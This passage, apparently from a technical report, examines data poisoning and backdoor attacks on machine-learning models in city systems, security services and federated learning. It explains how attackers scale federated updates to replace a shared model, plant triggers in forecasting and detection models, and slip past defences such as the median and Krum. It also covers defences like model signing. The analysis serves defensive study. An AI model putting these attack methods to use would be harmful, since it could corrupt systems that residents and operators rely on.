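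Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks* describes no individual case, and respondents might have counted attempts, ordinary bad data or malware in a downloaded model. Few organisations could tell whether someone had poisoned a model they use, particularly one bought from a vendor. The article also reports that 86% of respondents felt prepared for data poisoning. IO also sells a data privacy and compliance platform, so it benefits if companies worry about such attacks.

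The agencies may know of cases they can't publish, but the public evidence supports the narrower claim that attackers have tried to corrupt spam filters and shared malware collections through channels open to anyone.

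## Poisoning of smart-city models

Some city models also learn from whatever data the public sends them. A traffic map depends on data from drivers' phones, and a model that recognises ice or mud may depend on cameras in their cars. Other models get their data from a single contractor or department.

| Use | Who can write to the training data | Who would bear a silent bias | What might reveal it |
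|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic estimates and signals | Drivers with phones or connected cars, sensor contractor | Residents of streets that receive diverted traffic, people who wait longer at one junction | Separate traffic counts |
| Road-condition reports | Car owners, car makers, people who label images | Drivers and cyclists on roads that the model wrongly rates as safe | Inspections by repair crews |
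| Energy forecasts | Metering company, firms that manage solar panels and batteries | Customers in one part of the grid, through higher costs or unstable supply | The next day's meter readings |
| Camera analytics | Camera contractor, image-labelling firm | People whom the software miscounts or fails to see | Staff who check a sample of footage |
| Incident prediction | Police, dispatchers, clerks who code records | Residents of districts that get too few crews or too many patrols | Ambulance logs, insurance claims |

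### Traffic estimates and signals

A false reading sent to a running system changes its current output but may not change what its model learns. In early 2020 the artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart containing 99 phones through Berlin, and Google Maps mistook their slow movement for a traffic jam. *Road Traffic Poisoning of Navigation Apps* (2020) recounts that the app changed the road from green to red although there were no cars around. The paper warns that an attacker who fakes phones' positions could do the same anywhere in the world, and calls such attacks "road traffic poisoning". What Weckert did wasn't data poisoning by the definition used here, because nobody has shown that his phones changed what a model learned.

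False readings become training data if the operator stores them and retrains a model on them. Suppose a model predicts the speed on a street at 8 a.m. on Tuesdays by averaging the last 12 Tuesdays, and the true speed is always 50 km/h. An attacker who fakes a jam at 10 km/h on three of those mornings lowers the prediction to 40 km/h ((9 × 50 + 3 × 10) / 12). Each fake jam might last an hour on the live map, but the prediction won't fully recover until 12 weeks after the last one.

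Deleting the false readings may not be enough to repair the training data. If the live map sent drivers elsewhere on those mornings, road sensors counted fewer cars on the street and more on neighbouring streets. A traffic-volume model trained on these accurate counts would still learn a distorted pattern.

*Sensing Resource Allocation Against Data-Poisoning Attacks in Traffic Routing* (Yu, Thorpe and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to limit the immediate harm. The method groups possible attacks by the routing plan that would work best against each, then places sensors on the roads where readings distinguish the groups. The city can then choose a plan without identifying every false reading. The paper illustrates the method on a standard model of Anaheim, California, with more than 400 nodes and 900 road links.

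Services that collect readings from volunteers or paid workers often have little control over who contributes. Ramirez and colleagues describe an attack by Li and colleagues on TruthFinder, a method for working out the truth from conflicting reports. The attackers used only their own devices' readings and the results TruthFinder announced. Their software learned from earlier attempts, and its attacks became more successful over time.

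Some traffic signals use reinforcement learning, in which a controller tries different timings and receives a score for results such as shorter waits. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (2026) groups earlier attacks on such controllers by what the attacker needs. Some need full knowledge of the model, some need the ability to alter the score or insert false traffic records, and others need many colluding cars or fake identities. The paper considers a weaker attacker more realistic, one that sees only its own approach to the junction and can send a limited number of false reports.

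Such an attacker misleads a running controller, but if the controller keeps learning while in use, the same reports could also corrupt the score it learns from. Imaginary cars that never clear the junction would look like a long queue, and the controller might learn to give their road more green time at the expense of people on the cross street. Researchers have studied backdoors in learned traffic control since at least *Stop-and-Go* (2020).

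### Steering a transport model towards a target

Many poisoning attacks try to push a model as far as possible from its original state. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence*, instead steer it towards a particular model that the attacker has chosen, such as one that mistakes trucks for bikes. ITS stands for intelligent transportation systems. If S(x) is the model that results from training on data x, and y* is the attacker's target, the attacker makes small changes to x that reduce

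G(x) = |S(x) − y*|²

Transport models make this harder because they often have built-in limits, such as a minimum and maximum green time. When training reaches a limit, the result can change direction abruptly as the data changes, as the function |x| does at zero, and the ordinary gradient doesn't exist at that point. Wang and colleagues instead use a one-sided derivative, which measures the effect of moving the data in a given direction. In each round, the attacker finds the record with the most influence, moves it slightly in the direction that brings the model closest to the target, and retrains.

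They prove that after k rounds, starting from clean data x₀,

G(x_k) ≤ (1 − σ/L)ᵏ G(x₀)

Here σ is the smallest curvature of G in any direction and L is the largest. If σ/L is 0.1, the squared distance to the target falls below a tenth of its original value within 22 rounds.

The proof assumes that the attacker knows the model and all its training data, and that the permitted changes can produce the target. It also assumes that each dataset produces exactly one best model, which changes at a limited rate as the data changes. The most doubtful assumption is that G is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction like a bowl. The squared distance that Wang and colleagues say ensures this is bowl-shaped in the model's parameters, but not necessarily in the data. In their illustration, the trained model is |x|. If the target is 1, both x = 1 and x = −1 reach it, but x = 0 doesn't,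 so G has two low points with a hump between them.

The assumption also fails for the support vector machine in the experiment. Moving a record that is already far from the boundary does not change that model, so G is flat in that direction. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the attack than the proof is.

The model in the experiment predicted lane changes from a car's sideways speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead, using recordings from the US-101 freeway. Before the attack, its F1 score was 0.96 and the weights of the two features were −7.64 and −13.34. The attacker wanted to make the weights equal and did so by slightly altering four records. A standard gradient attack made slower progress and stopped early.

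Wang and colleagues don't report the number of training records, so the share that was poisoned is unknown. They also don't report the error rate after the attack, and a model with equal weights might still predict lane changes fairly well. They leave neural networks to future work, because the same data can produce many different trained networks.

### Road-condition reports

Cars can train a model to recognise road surfaces through federated learning, which keeps their camera images on the vehicle. In *FedTrident*, Liu and Papadimitratos (2026) simulated 100 cars training such a model, with 20 taking part in each of 60 rounds. Thirty of the cars were malicious and labelled one hazardous surface as a safer one. The images came from a public dataset recorded by cameras on real vehicles.

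In the most detailed task, the model had to distinguish 27 types of surface, and the malicious cars labelled wet mud as smooth, dry asphalt. With ResNet-18, a standard image model, the attack lowered overall accuracy only from 60.6% to 59.5%. But the model correctly identified 42.0% of wet-mud images, down from 73.2%, and mistook 30.2% of them for smooth, dry asphalt, up from 0.2%.

This is a silent bias. If each surface makes up 1/27 of the test images, the group-error formula predicts that a 31.2-point fall on one surface lowers overall accuracy by about 1.15 points, almost exactly the measured drop. The other 26 surfaces together therefore account for almost none of the loss. With another model, DeiT-Tiny, recognition of wet mud fell by 51.8 points and overall accuracy by 2.1.

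The attack was much easier to notice in three simpler tasks with three to six classes each. Averaged over those tasks and six models, recognition of the attacked class fell by 43 points and overall accuracy fell by 9.6 points. A city that needs only a few broad categories therefore has some protection, because each category has more weight in overall accuracy.

Taking control of 30% of a real fleet would be difficult for an outsider, but perhaps feasible for a car maker or someone who spreads malware through a software update. The attack also did more damage when the cars had data from different kinds of road, as real cars would. In one test, the model recognised 60.3% of images of the attacked surface when all the cars had similar data, and 38.1% when their data varied.

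The defence in *FedTrident* filters out suspicious updates, excludes cars that keep sending them, and subtracts their earlier contributions. It raised recognition of wet mud in the ResNet-18 test to 74.8%. In the simpler tasks, the defended models recognised the attacked surface more often on average than unattacked models did (81.1% against 76.3%), but their overall accuracy was slightly lower. One possible reason is that the defence rejects a round if recognition of the suspected target surface drops too far, which favours that surface.

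Cars can also exchange safety messages containing their position and speed. In *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, Demir, Erpek and colleagues (2025) tested a model that detects cars flooding the network with these messages. They used 64,779 simulated samples from morning traffic, spread over 94 vehicles. The vehicles shared model parameters directly with their neighbours, without a central server.

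In the first attack, the attacker changed every "malicious" label to "benign" in some vehicles' training data. The poisoned vehicles were those in the largest connected groups. The network missed 56% of malicious messages with 25 vehicles poisoned and 84% with 70. Demir and colleagues don't give the miss rate for a clean network, but a single vehicle that trained alone on clean data missed 23%.

The second attack planted a backdoor. In a vehicle that trained its model alone, poisoning a tenth of the training data caused the model to miss 94% of malicious messages with the trigger. It missed 26% of malicious messages without the trigger, about the same as before the attack, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

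When the vehicles shared parameters, poisoning ten of them fooled the network just over 20% of the time on average, and reaching 90% took 70 poisoned vehicles. Demir and colleagues conclude that sharing makes the network more resilient. But poisoning a vehicle that trains alone affects only that vehicle. If ten of the 94 vehicles trained alone on poisoned data and let through 94% of triggered messages, while the others let through 1.5% (the rate for the clean vehicle they tested), the average would be about 11%. By this comparison, sharing made the poisoned vehicles harder to fool but the clean ones easier to fool.

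### Energy forecasts

Operators can usually check a demand forecast the next day, when the meter readings arrive. A constant bias against one area should show up quickly, unless whoever caused it also controls the meters. A backdoor avoids this check by staying dormant until its trigger appears.

*Mind the Intention* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor designed for models that forecast the output of small local energy sources such as solar panels. Grid operators use these forecasts to decide how to run the network. The researchers choose the false forecast pattern by the harm it would do to the operator, whereas earlier backdoor attacks on forecasting models aimed to match a simple false pattern as closely as possible.

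The attackers first scale different parts of the forecast by up to 30% to find the hours when an error would do the most damage. They then search past records for real patterns that would be especially damaging if the model predicted them at those hours, and adjust those patterns within physical limits. The false forecast looks plausible because something very similar has happened before. They also choose which data series to alter and where to place the trigger.

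In tests on three grid-operation tasks, this attack did more damage than existing attacks. In one comparison, it caused a larger operating loss than an earlier attack while changing the forecast less. An operator who monitors only the average forecast error could therefore miss it. A 20% error in one hour raises the day's average error by only 0.8 percentage points, even if that hour is the evening peak.

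Chen and colleagues call this a black-box attack because the attacker doesn't know the forecasting model's design or parameters. However, the attacker can see the inputs and outputs of both the model and the operator's planning task, change the training data, and later insert the trigger into live readings. A company that manages thousands of solar panels and supplies their data might have much of this access, because the same feed serves both training and daily forecasts. An earlier attack that also targeted the operator's costs needed less planning, but it poisoned half of the training samples and worked on a much simpler model.

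### Camera analytics

The models that count cars or spot pedestrians are usually object detectors, which draw a box around each object and label it. A backdoored detector can get one object wrong while detecting the rest of the scene correctly. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, describes attacks that make objects disappear from a detector's output or change their labels, for example from a car to a person. It lists video surveillance among the uses at risk.

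Many defences built for image classifiers don't carry over to object detectors because they assume that each image has one label, according to *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026). ODSCAN, a defence adapted to detectors, works only against attacks that turn one particular class of object into another.

The fixed position of most city cameras may also make an attack easier. If the trigger resembled something permanently in view, such as a sign on one street, it would be active in every image from that camera without anyone having to place it there. The backdoor could then make the detector undercount pedestrians on that street all year, and the city might give them a shorter crossing time. The undercount would appear in a test on that camera's footage, but not in a test on images from elsewhere.

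### Incident prediction and feedback loops

A biased prediction can also affect what data a city collects next. Police departments have used tools such as PredPol, which predicts "hot spot" crime neighbourhoods, according to Ahmad and colleagues. Officers who patrol those neighbourhoods find crimes there, and their reports become training data.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To Predict and Serve?*, applied a published version of PredPol's method to police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. Survey-based estimates suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but police had recorded it mostly in a few neighbourhoods. The algorithm would have sent officers back to those neighbourhoods, and Black residents would have faced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents. Lum and Isaac then simulated extra patrols finding 20% more crime wherever the algorithm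 sent them. Its predictions for those places rose further, although the underlying crime hadn't changed.

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) explained this with a mathematical model of an urn containing balls of two colours, one for each district. Every day the police draw a ball, patrol the matching district and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. If one district has a slightly higher crime rate, nearly all patrols eventually go there, instead of a slightly larger share. If the rates are equal, patrols settle into a split that depends heavily on the first few draws.

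The same process could preserve the effect of a poisoning attack long after the attack ended. Suppose two districts have the same number of road hazards, and inspectors find them in proportion to the hours they spend in each district. A contractor deletes some of one district's records once, leaving it with 45% of the total. The city then retrains its model every quarter on the latest quarter's records. If it divides inspection hours in proportion to those records, the split stays at 45% to 55% indefinitely. If it favours the district with more records more strongly, for example by dividing hours in proportion to the square of each district's record count, that district's share rises from 55% to 60%, 69%, 83% and then 96% in a year.

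Ensign and colleagues propose giving discoveries less weight in places that officers visit often. If officers visit a district on a share p of days and find an average of λ crimes on each of those days, weighting each discovery by 1/p makes the expected daily total p × λ × 1/p = λ, which doesn't depend on how often they visit. This corrects for patrol frequency, but not for false or deleted records. Reports from residents also weaken the feedback loop, as long as residents of every district are equally willing to call.

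### Confirmed incidents in cities

There is no publicly confirmed case of someone poisoning the training data of a deployed city model. The Berlin handcart comes closest, but it affected a private company's live map, and there is no evidence that it affected training.

Break-ins to street equipment are better documented than model poisoning. In April 2025, someone tampered with crosswalk buttons in several Californian cities so that they played imitations of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. The case shows that an outsider could alter a street device, but the recordings didn't enter any model's training data. Someone with similar access to a traffic counter could falsify its readings for months, but this would poison a model only if the city or its vendor trained one on those readings.

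As with security products, the lack of confirmed poisoning cases is only weak evidence that none have occurred, because a city whose model underrated one district would probably blame a faulty sensor or careless data entry.

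## How bias passes from one organisation to another

A bias that begins in a contractor's files usually passes through several organisations before it affects anyone. Each of them has a reason to check what it receives, so one might expect somebody along the way to notice. The argument that the bias can still get through has four premises:

1. Each organisation checks what it receives against what it expects.
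2. A silent bias barely changes the overall figures, so it passes those checks.
3. No organisation sees both the raw data and what eventually happened to the people affected.
4. Later training does not reliably remove the bias.

If all four hold, every check can succeed while the bias still reaches the user. The argument shows that this can happen but not how often.

The premises aren't equally well supported. Overall figures hide a small group's results as a matter of simple arithmetic, and experiments support the claim that bias survives later training, at least for planted backdoors and some planted preferences. The claim about what each organisation can see is weaker, because it depends on contracts and privacy rules that a city can change. Hershkovitz claims that organisations that deploy language models rarely re-verify the stages of training behind them, but gives no figures.

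### One bias through five handovers

In the earlier example, a sensor contractor withholds the records of half of one district's 100 serious collisions. Suppose the district is the harbour, which accounts for 1,000 of the city's 50,000 incident records a year, and that an employee of the contractor withheld the records by changing a camera setting.

| Handover | What passes on | What the receiver checks | Information lost |
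|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor to data platform | 950 harbour reports instead of 1,000 | File format, plausible values, total volume (down 0.1%) | Raw video, camera settings |
| Platform to model vendor | 49,950 records with the clerks' codes | Duplicates, blank fields, totals against last year's | Clerks' written notes, logs of camera faults |
| Vendor to city | The model and a test report | City-wide miss rate against the limit in the contract | Results by district, training records |
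| City to dispatchers | A ranked list of incidents | Whether the top of the list looks urgent | Scores, reasons for a low rank |
| Dispatchers to city managers | A log of responses | Average response time | Incidents that no crew attended |

Serious collisions fall from 10% to 5.3% of the harbour's records, so the model learns to rank harbour incidents lower. Suppose it then misses 20% of serious collisions there, up from 10%.

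The vendor tests the model on records set aside from the same export, so the withheld harbour collisions are missing from the test too. The harbour therefore supplies about 1% of the serious collisions in the test instead of 2%, and the measured city-wide miss rate is 10.1%, compared with 10.2% on complete data. Withholding records biases the model and also reduces the harbour's weight in the test. If the contract allows a miss rate of 12%, the city accepts the model.

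The problem can't show up in the response log either, because the log covers only the incidents that crews attended. Average response time might even improve if crews make fewer trips to the harbour.

### How someone could catch it

The ambulance service probably attended most of the harbour's 100 serious collisions, but the platform lists only 50. Anyone who compared the two lists would see the gap without testing the model. Records from an independent source can therefore refute the argument, but only if somebody compares them with the platform's records district by district.

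The source also has to be independent in its errors. Suppose two sources each miss a share p of collisions, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. The share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If the contractor's cameras and the ambulance service's log each miss 10% of collisions, they both miss 1% of collisions when their errors are unrelated, 5.5% when the correlation between their errors is 0.5, and 10% when they always miss the same ones. If the ambulance service gets most of its harbour calls from the cameras, its log adds little to the camera data because it will tend to miss the same collisions.

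The organisations could also catch the bias by jointly testing the model on an agreed set of incidents with known outcomes. Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026) simulated something similar in *BRFID*, with three organisations that jointly built an intrusion detection system (IDS). Each trained 100 decision trees on its own network traffic, and all 300 trees voted on each new connection. One organisation reversed up to 60% of its labels.

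The accuracy of the combined detector never changed by more than 0.02 percentage points, because the 200 clean trees outvoted the attacker's 100. On a shared test set, the attacker's trees scored 84.3%, down from 99.96%, so testing each organisation's trees separately would have shown which organisation to suspect.

This is good evidence that joint testing works against a crude attack. The attacker reversed labels at random, which damages everything a little. With 20% of the labels reversed, the attacker's trees still scored 99.8%. If the attacker had mislabelled only one type of intrusion that made up 0.1% of the test set, the trees' score could have fallen by at most about 0.1 percentage points. A test for silent bias would need separate results for each type of intrusion or, in the city's case, for each district.

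The experiment was also a single simulation, and the 84.3% figure is hard to explain. If an organisation reverses 60% of its labels at random, trees trained on those labels should be wrong more often than right.

Clean local data might also dilute the bias. More records from the same cameras wouldn't help, because they would have the same gap. If road inspectors supplied 200 complete harbour records, 20 of them for serious collisions, the apparent rate of serious collisions would rise only from 5.3% to 6.1% (70 out of 1,150). Raising it to 9% would take 3,550 complete records, nearly four times as many as the contractor supplied. A city that knew which records were incomplete would do better to leave them out. Dilution is even less effective against a backdoor.

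### One model for forty clients

Suppose the security provider has 40 clients. An intruder on one client's network spends weeks making ordinary backups with a common tool, as in the earlier example, and analysts correctly mark 300 of the resulting alerts as harmless. The other 39 clients rarely use the tool and produce 20 such alerts between them. About 94% of the shared model's training data on the tool therefore comes from the intruder. After the next retraining, the model ranks these alerts low for every client, and the intruder can use the tool to steal files from clients whose alert data he never touched.

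A shared model also makes errors happen together. Suppose the same attack hits all n clients and each client's model misses it with probability p. The expected number of misses is np, whether the clients share a model or not. The variance is

np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between any two clients' errors. With 40 clients and a 10% miss rate, the average is always four misses. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is 1.9, and at least one client is almost certain to catch the attack and can warn the others. If the errors always coincide, the standard deviation is 12, because one attack in ten gets past all 40 clients and the rest get past none. A report that gives only the average miss rate wouldn't show the difference.

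Real clients would fall somewhere in between, because their networks differ. Sharing also has advantages. When an analyst finds the theft at one client, one correction protects all 40, and a model trained on 40 networks may well have a lower miss rate than any client could achieve alone.

The provider can find a bias against one client by comparing that client's results with the others', but not if the same bias affects every client. Hershkovitz warns of synchronised distortions across sectors that no sector can detect alone. That seems too strong, since a client that investigates its own thefts could discover what the model missed. The warning is also a prediction that no measured case supports.

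### When one agency's output trains another's model

Suppose the city publishes the serious collisions that its ranking placed near the top, and a regional road authority uses them to train a model for its safety budget. With a 20% miss rate, the harbour has 80 collisions on the list instead of 90. The authority treats the list as the truth. If its own model misses a tenth of the listed collisions in every district, the harbour has 72 instead of 81. The relative shortfall is still 11%, so the extra step has not changed the bias.

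The authority then publishes a risk map that bases its assessment of the harbour on the ranking. The city wants an independent check on its vendor, so it compares the ranking with the map. The two agree about the harbour, but this is not independent evidence that the ranking is right.

Something similar has already happened among antivirus companies. In the Kaspersky experiment described earlier, anyone who counted the vendors flagging the harmless files would have seen strong agreement on a false verdict.

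### Training together without sharing records

Organisations that can't pool their records, perhaps for privacy reasons, can still train a model together through federated learning. A server sends the current model to the participants. Each participant trains it on its own records and returns the change in the parameters, called an update. The server averages the updates, applies the result to the model and starts another round. With K participants, current parameters w and updates Δ₁ to Δ_K, the new parameters are

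w′ = w + (η/K)(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_K)

where η sets how large a step the server takes.

The original method gives more weight to participants with more records. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses equal weights instead, because a malicious participant can exaggerate how many records it has. If ten agencies have 1,000 records each and one claims 9,000, that agency gets half the total weight.

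Equal weights don't stop a participant from inflating the update itself. Suppose the attacker wants the shared model to have parameters m. He sends

Δ = (K/η)(m − w)

The server's averaging cancels the factor K/η, so the new model is m plus the honest participants' average contribution. Late in training, honest updates are small, so the result is close to m. This lets one participant replace the model in a single round. According to *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), attackers usually don't know K or η but can estimate K/η by trial.

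In an example with a single parameter, nine agencies report updates of 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1. The attacker, who runs the tenth agency, wants the average of all ten updates to be 2. He guesses that the other nine add up to 9 and reports 11, so the mean becomes 20/10 = 2.

### When the defence ignores an honest district

Researchers call participants who may send anything "Byzantine", and have proposed many ways of combining updates that limit such participants' influence. One uses the median of each parameter instead of the mean. In the example, the median stays at 1.0 whether the tenth agency reports 11 or 1,100. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, which gives 1.025. Another rule, Krum, adds up the squared distances from each update to its nearest neighbours and keeps only the update with the smallest total.

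Now suppose the tenth agency is honest. It serves the harbour, where fog and lorries make collisions different from those elsewhere, and its correct update is 3. The mean would be 1.2, but the median would still be 1.0 and the trimmed mean 1.025, as they were with the attacker. The harbour will be unusual in the next round too, so the defence will keep filtering out its updates and silently introduce a bias of its own.

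The mean, at 1.2, is also a poor fit for the harbour's update of 3, but the harbour does have some influence on it, whereas the median would be the same if the harbour had reported 1.1. The median would still score better on an overall metric such as the average distance between the agencies' own updates and the combined one, which is 0.28 with the median and 0.36 with the mean. This is because the median always minimises that average distance.

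*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) acknowledges that filtering out outliers may discard minority perspectives. A small study, *The Impact of Data Distribution on Fairness and Robustness in Federated Learning* (2021), found that fairness and resistance to poisoning can decline much faster than accuracy as participants' data become less alike.

Some systems try to help badly served participants by giving them more influence, which makes the problem worse. In one such scheme, each participant multiplies its update by its own loss, so a district with three times the loss sends an update three times as large. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FUSE* that the server receives only the product, so it cannot tell whether a large update is an ordinary one scaled up by a badly served district or one inflated by an attacker.

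The solution gives the server 20 trusted, labelled examples of each class. The server uses them to calculate what an update from each class would look like. An honest update should be some mixture of these. The server first rejects updates that are far too large, then those that don't fit any mixture.

In each round of the experiments, four attackers joined ten honest participants. Under the most damaging of seven attacks, accuracy for the worst-served tenth of participants on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs, was 63.6% with *FUSE*. It was 30.5% with FLTrust, the best existing method, which compares each update with one that the server trains on a small clean dataset. Accuracy fell to 9.8% with Krum and 1.3% with the trimmed mean.

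Without an attack, *FUSE* was 1.2 to 2.6 points less accurate than the best alternative on three of the four datasets, and it still rejected up to 9.7% of honest updates from badly served participants. Its guarantees assume that participants differ only in how common each class is. They would cover a district where serious collisions are more common than elsewhere, but not one like the harbour, where collisions look different.

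### What the benchmarks found

Zhang and colleagues tested 15 attacks against 17 defences in 2,040 combinations of methods and settings. Most defences did much worse when participants had different mixes of data. In one group of tests on handwritten digits, median aggregation averaged 91.9% accuracy under attack when participants had similar data, but only 52.3% when their data differed. With differing data, plain averaging reached 47.0%, better than Krum (45.5%) and the trimmed mean (39.8%). FLTrust did best, at 88.3%. The researchers conclude that almost no defence is robust when participants have differing data, which is normal for city districts and companies.

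Dao and colleagues studied backdoor attacks in which the attacker controlled a tenth of the participants. They compared modest updates spread over many rounds with scaled-up updates sent in one round. The figures below show how often the model misclassified CIFAR-10 images containing the trigger as the attacker wanted, averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack period.

| How the server combines updates | Modest updates over many rounds | Scaled updates in one round |
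|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58.2% | 99.4% |
| Median | 59.5% | 49.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% |

The trimmed mean almost eliminated the scaled attack but did worse than plain averaging against the patient attack, whose updates looked too ordinary to trim. Krum worked well against the patient attack but poorly against the scaled one, because the scaled updates were close to each other and so looked like a consensus. On a handwriting dataset, Krum stopped both attacks. It failed completely on both datasets against the strongest attack, which optimises the trigger itself.

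The median's one advantage was that the backdoor faded sooner after the patient attack on CIFAR-10 stopped. The backdoor kept working on more than half of the images for another 6 rounds with the median, compared with 263 with plain averaging.

The two benchmarks disagree about FLAME, a defence that groups similar updates, limits their size and adds noise. Zhang and colleagues rank it among the best. In one of Dao and colleagues' tests, only 4.1% of the updates it rejected came from attackers. Rejecting updates at random would have done better, since attackers sent at least 10% of the updates in the rounds counted. Differences in set-up may explain the disagreement. Dao and colleagues began their attacks on an already trained model and used a random sample of participants in each round, while Zhang and colleagues used all participants.

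A wide spread of updates is hard to interpret because it can mean either a bold attack or ordinary differences in data, as Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *FAROS*. Their defence adjusts to the spread in each round and becomes more lenient when it is wide, to avoid penalising honest participants.

*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains more generally why defences fail. Rules that detect outliers stop large deviations, while retraining the combined model on clean data undoes small ones. An attacker facing only one of these defences can choose a deviation of the size it handles badly. The researchers broke 13 defences this way with at most four malicious participants out of 20, and sometimes only one. Their attacker knew the defence's settings and saw every honest update before sending a malicious one, which is far more than a real agency would know.

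Three defences that combined both approaches withstood every attack in their tests. They need a small clean dataset, which in one case was 2,000 images, or 4% of the training data. A city would have to get this dataset from somewhere other than the participants. If the dataset contained few harbour incidents, retraining on it might undo some of what the model had learned from the harbour's honest updates.

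Most of these results concern overall accuracy or backdoors, so they provide little evidence about silent bias. One attack that Zhang and colleagues tested, called Mimic, copies an honest participant's update, which gives that participant's data extra weight. Overall accuracy is the wrong measure for an attack that shifts influence between participants. By that measure, Mimic was the weakest of the eight attacks on model updates, with average accuracy on handwritten digits of 93.7%, compared with 95.1% without an attack. *Fairis* makes a similar point about attacks on fairness. If an attacker keeps accuracy normal, the malicious update can lie within the usual range, where rules that measure distance would not reject it.

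### Why secure aggregation hides the culprit

An update can reveal information about the records used to compute it, so some federated systems use secure aggregation, which gives the server only the sum of all the updates. In a common version, each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each masked update looks like noise, but the random numbers cancel when the server adds the updates together.

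In the example with the attacker, the server would receive a total of 20 and calculate a mean of 2. It would receive the same total if all ten agencies had reported 2. It can't take a median, trim the extremes or run Krum, because all of these need the individual updates. Dao and colleagues assume a server that receives every update unmasked, so their results for these rules don't apply to a server that receives only the total.

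The operator can still test the combined model district by district and may discover a bias, but won't know which agency caused it. The operator could repeat the round without one of the agencies and compare the totals. If the total falls from 20 to 9, the missing agency's update was 11. But this reveals what secure aggregation was supposed to hide, and the operator could expose any honest agency's update in the same way.

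A compromise is to add up the updates in small groups. If the ten agencies form five pairs, four pairs average about 1 and the attacker's pair averages about 6. The operator then has two suspects, one of them innocent, and each agency's update is concealed only by being combined with one other. An honest harbour agency that reported 3 would bring its pair's average to about 2, and that pair would stand out too.

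## What provenance records and signatures can prove

A city that finds a bias in its model will want to know which supplier caused it. Provenance records, which describe where data or a model came from and what people did to it on the way, can help answer that. Cryptography can make it hard to alter these records unnoticed, but it can't ensure that they were accurate to begin with.

### From a hash to a build record

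Suppose the sensor contractor sends the city's data platform a file of harbour records along with the file's hash. If someone deletes a record on the way, the hash the platform calculates won't match the one the contractor sent, which shows that the file has changed. But someone who can replace the file can often replace the hash too.

A contractor can sign a file digitally using a pair of matching keys, one secret and one public. Its software uses the secret key and the file's hash to produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the file. A valid signature shows that whoever held the secret key signed exactly this file. It doesn't show that the file is accurate or that nobody stole the key.

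Signatures on separate files don't reveal whether someone has removed a file from the collection, or in what order people made changes. An append-only log can show both, because the hash of each entry depends on all the earlier ones:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the i-th entry, H is the hash function and hᵢ is the log's hash after that entry. Changing the 40th entry changes h₄₀ and every later hash. The platform's operator could recalculate all of them, so someone outside has to keep a recent hash for comparison. If the model vendor saves the latest hash every Friday, the operator can't secretly change entries made before the last save.

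In a signed build record, the vendor states that a finished model with a certain hash came from a dataset, a base model and training code with certain hashes. Software developers already use a format called in-toto for such statements. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) explains that a framework called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) arranges these practices into levels of maturity. At SLSA's higher levels, the service that builds the software, rather than the developer, signs the record. This matters because a dishonest vendor that writes its own record can list one dataset and train on another.

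### Signing a model

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has adapted these tools to AI in a specification called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, June 2025) presented it. The publisher's software hashes every file in the model, lists the hashes in an in-toto statement and signs the list. The buyer's software checks the signature, recalculates the hashes and compares them with the list.

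A publisher can sign with its own long-lived key or use Sigstore, a free signing service. *Sentry* (2025) describes how Sigstore checks the signer's identity through an existing online account and records the identity and signature in a public log. Sigstore's certificates expire quickly, so a stolen one is less useful than a stolen long-lived key.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry body called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), distinguishes three kinds of signed claim. A publisher can claim that a file is the one it released, that it made the model from certain inputs by a certain process, or that the model has a certain property, such as a test score. When the paper came out in September 2025, OMS handled the first kind, and the developers of OMS planned to add signed records of origin later. CoSAI also recommends signing a model right after training and again on publication,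 because an insider could alter it in between.

The same paper's claim that signing completely eliminates the risk of a distributor altering a model is true only for buyers who check the signature, and only for the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers often sign the weights but leave templates and other supporting files unsigned. An attacker could then change the chat template, as in the Hugging Face case described earlier, without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole release, and checking all of it when the model runs, prevents this.

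Some large publishers have adopted model signing. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF reports that OMS has also been built into Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets. Signing was rare a few years ago. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in only 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face repositories, though those changes used an older kind of signature.

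Signature checking lags behind signing. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, buyers still have to arrange checks on the models they download. A tool included in a Red Hat product can check a model automatically before it starts, but only for workloads an operator has marked.

Signing also takes computing time. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that the largest models exceed a terabyte and that every transformation of a model requires new hashes and a new signature. A city's ranking model is probably small enough that the added time doesn't matter.

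### When the signed model isn't the one people run

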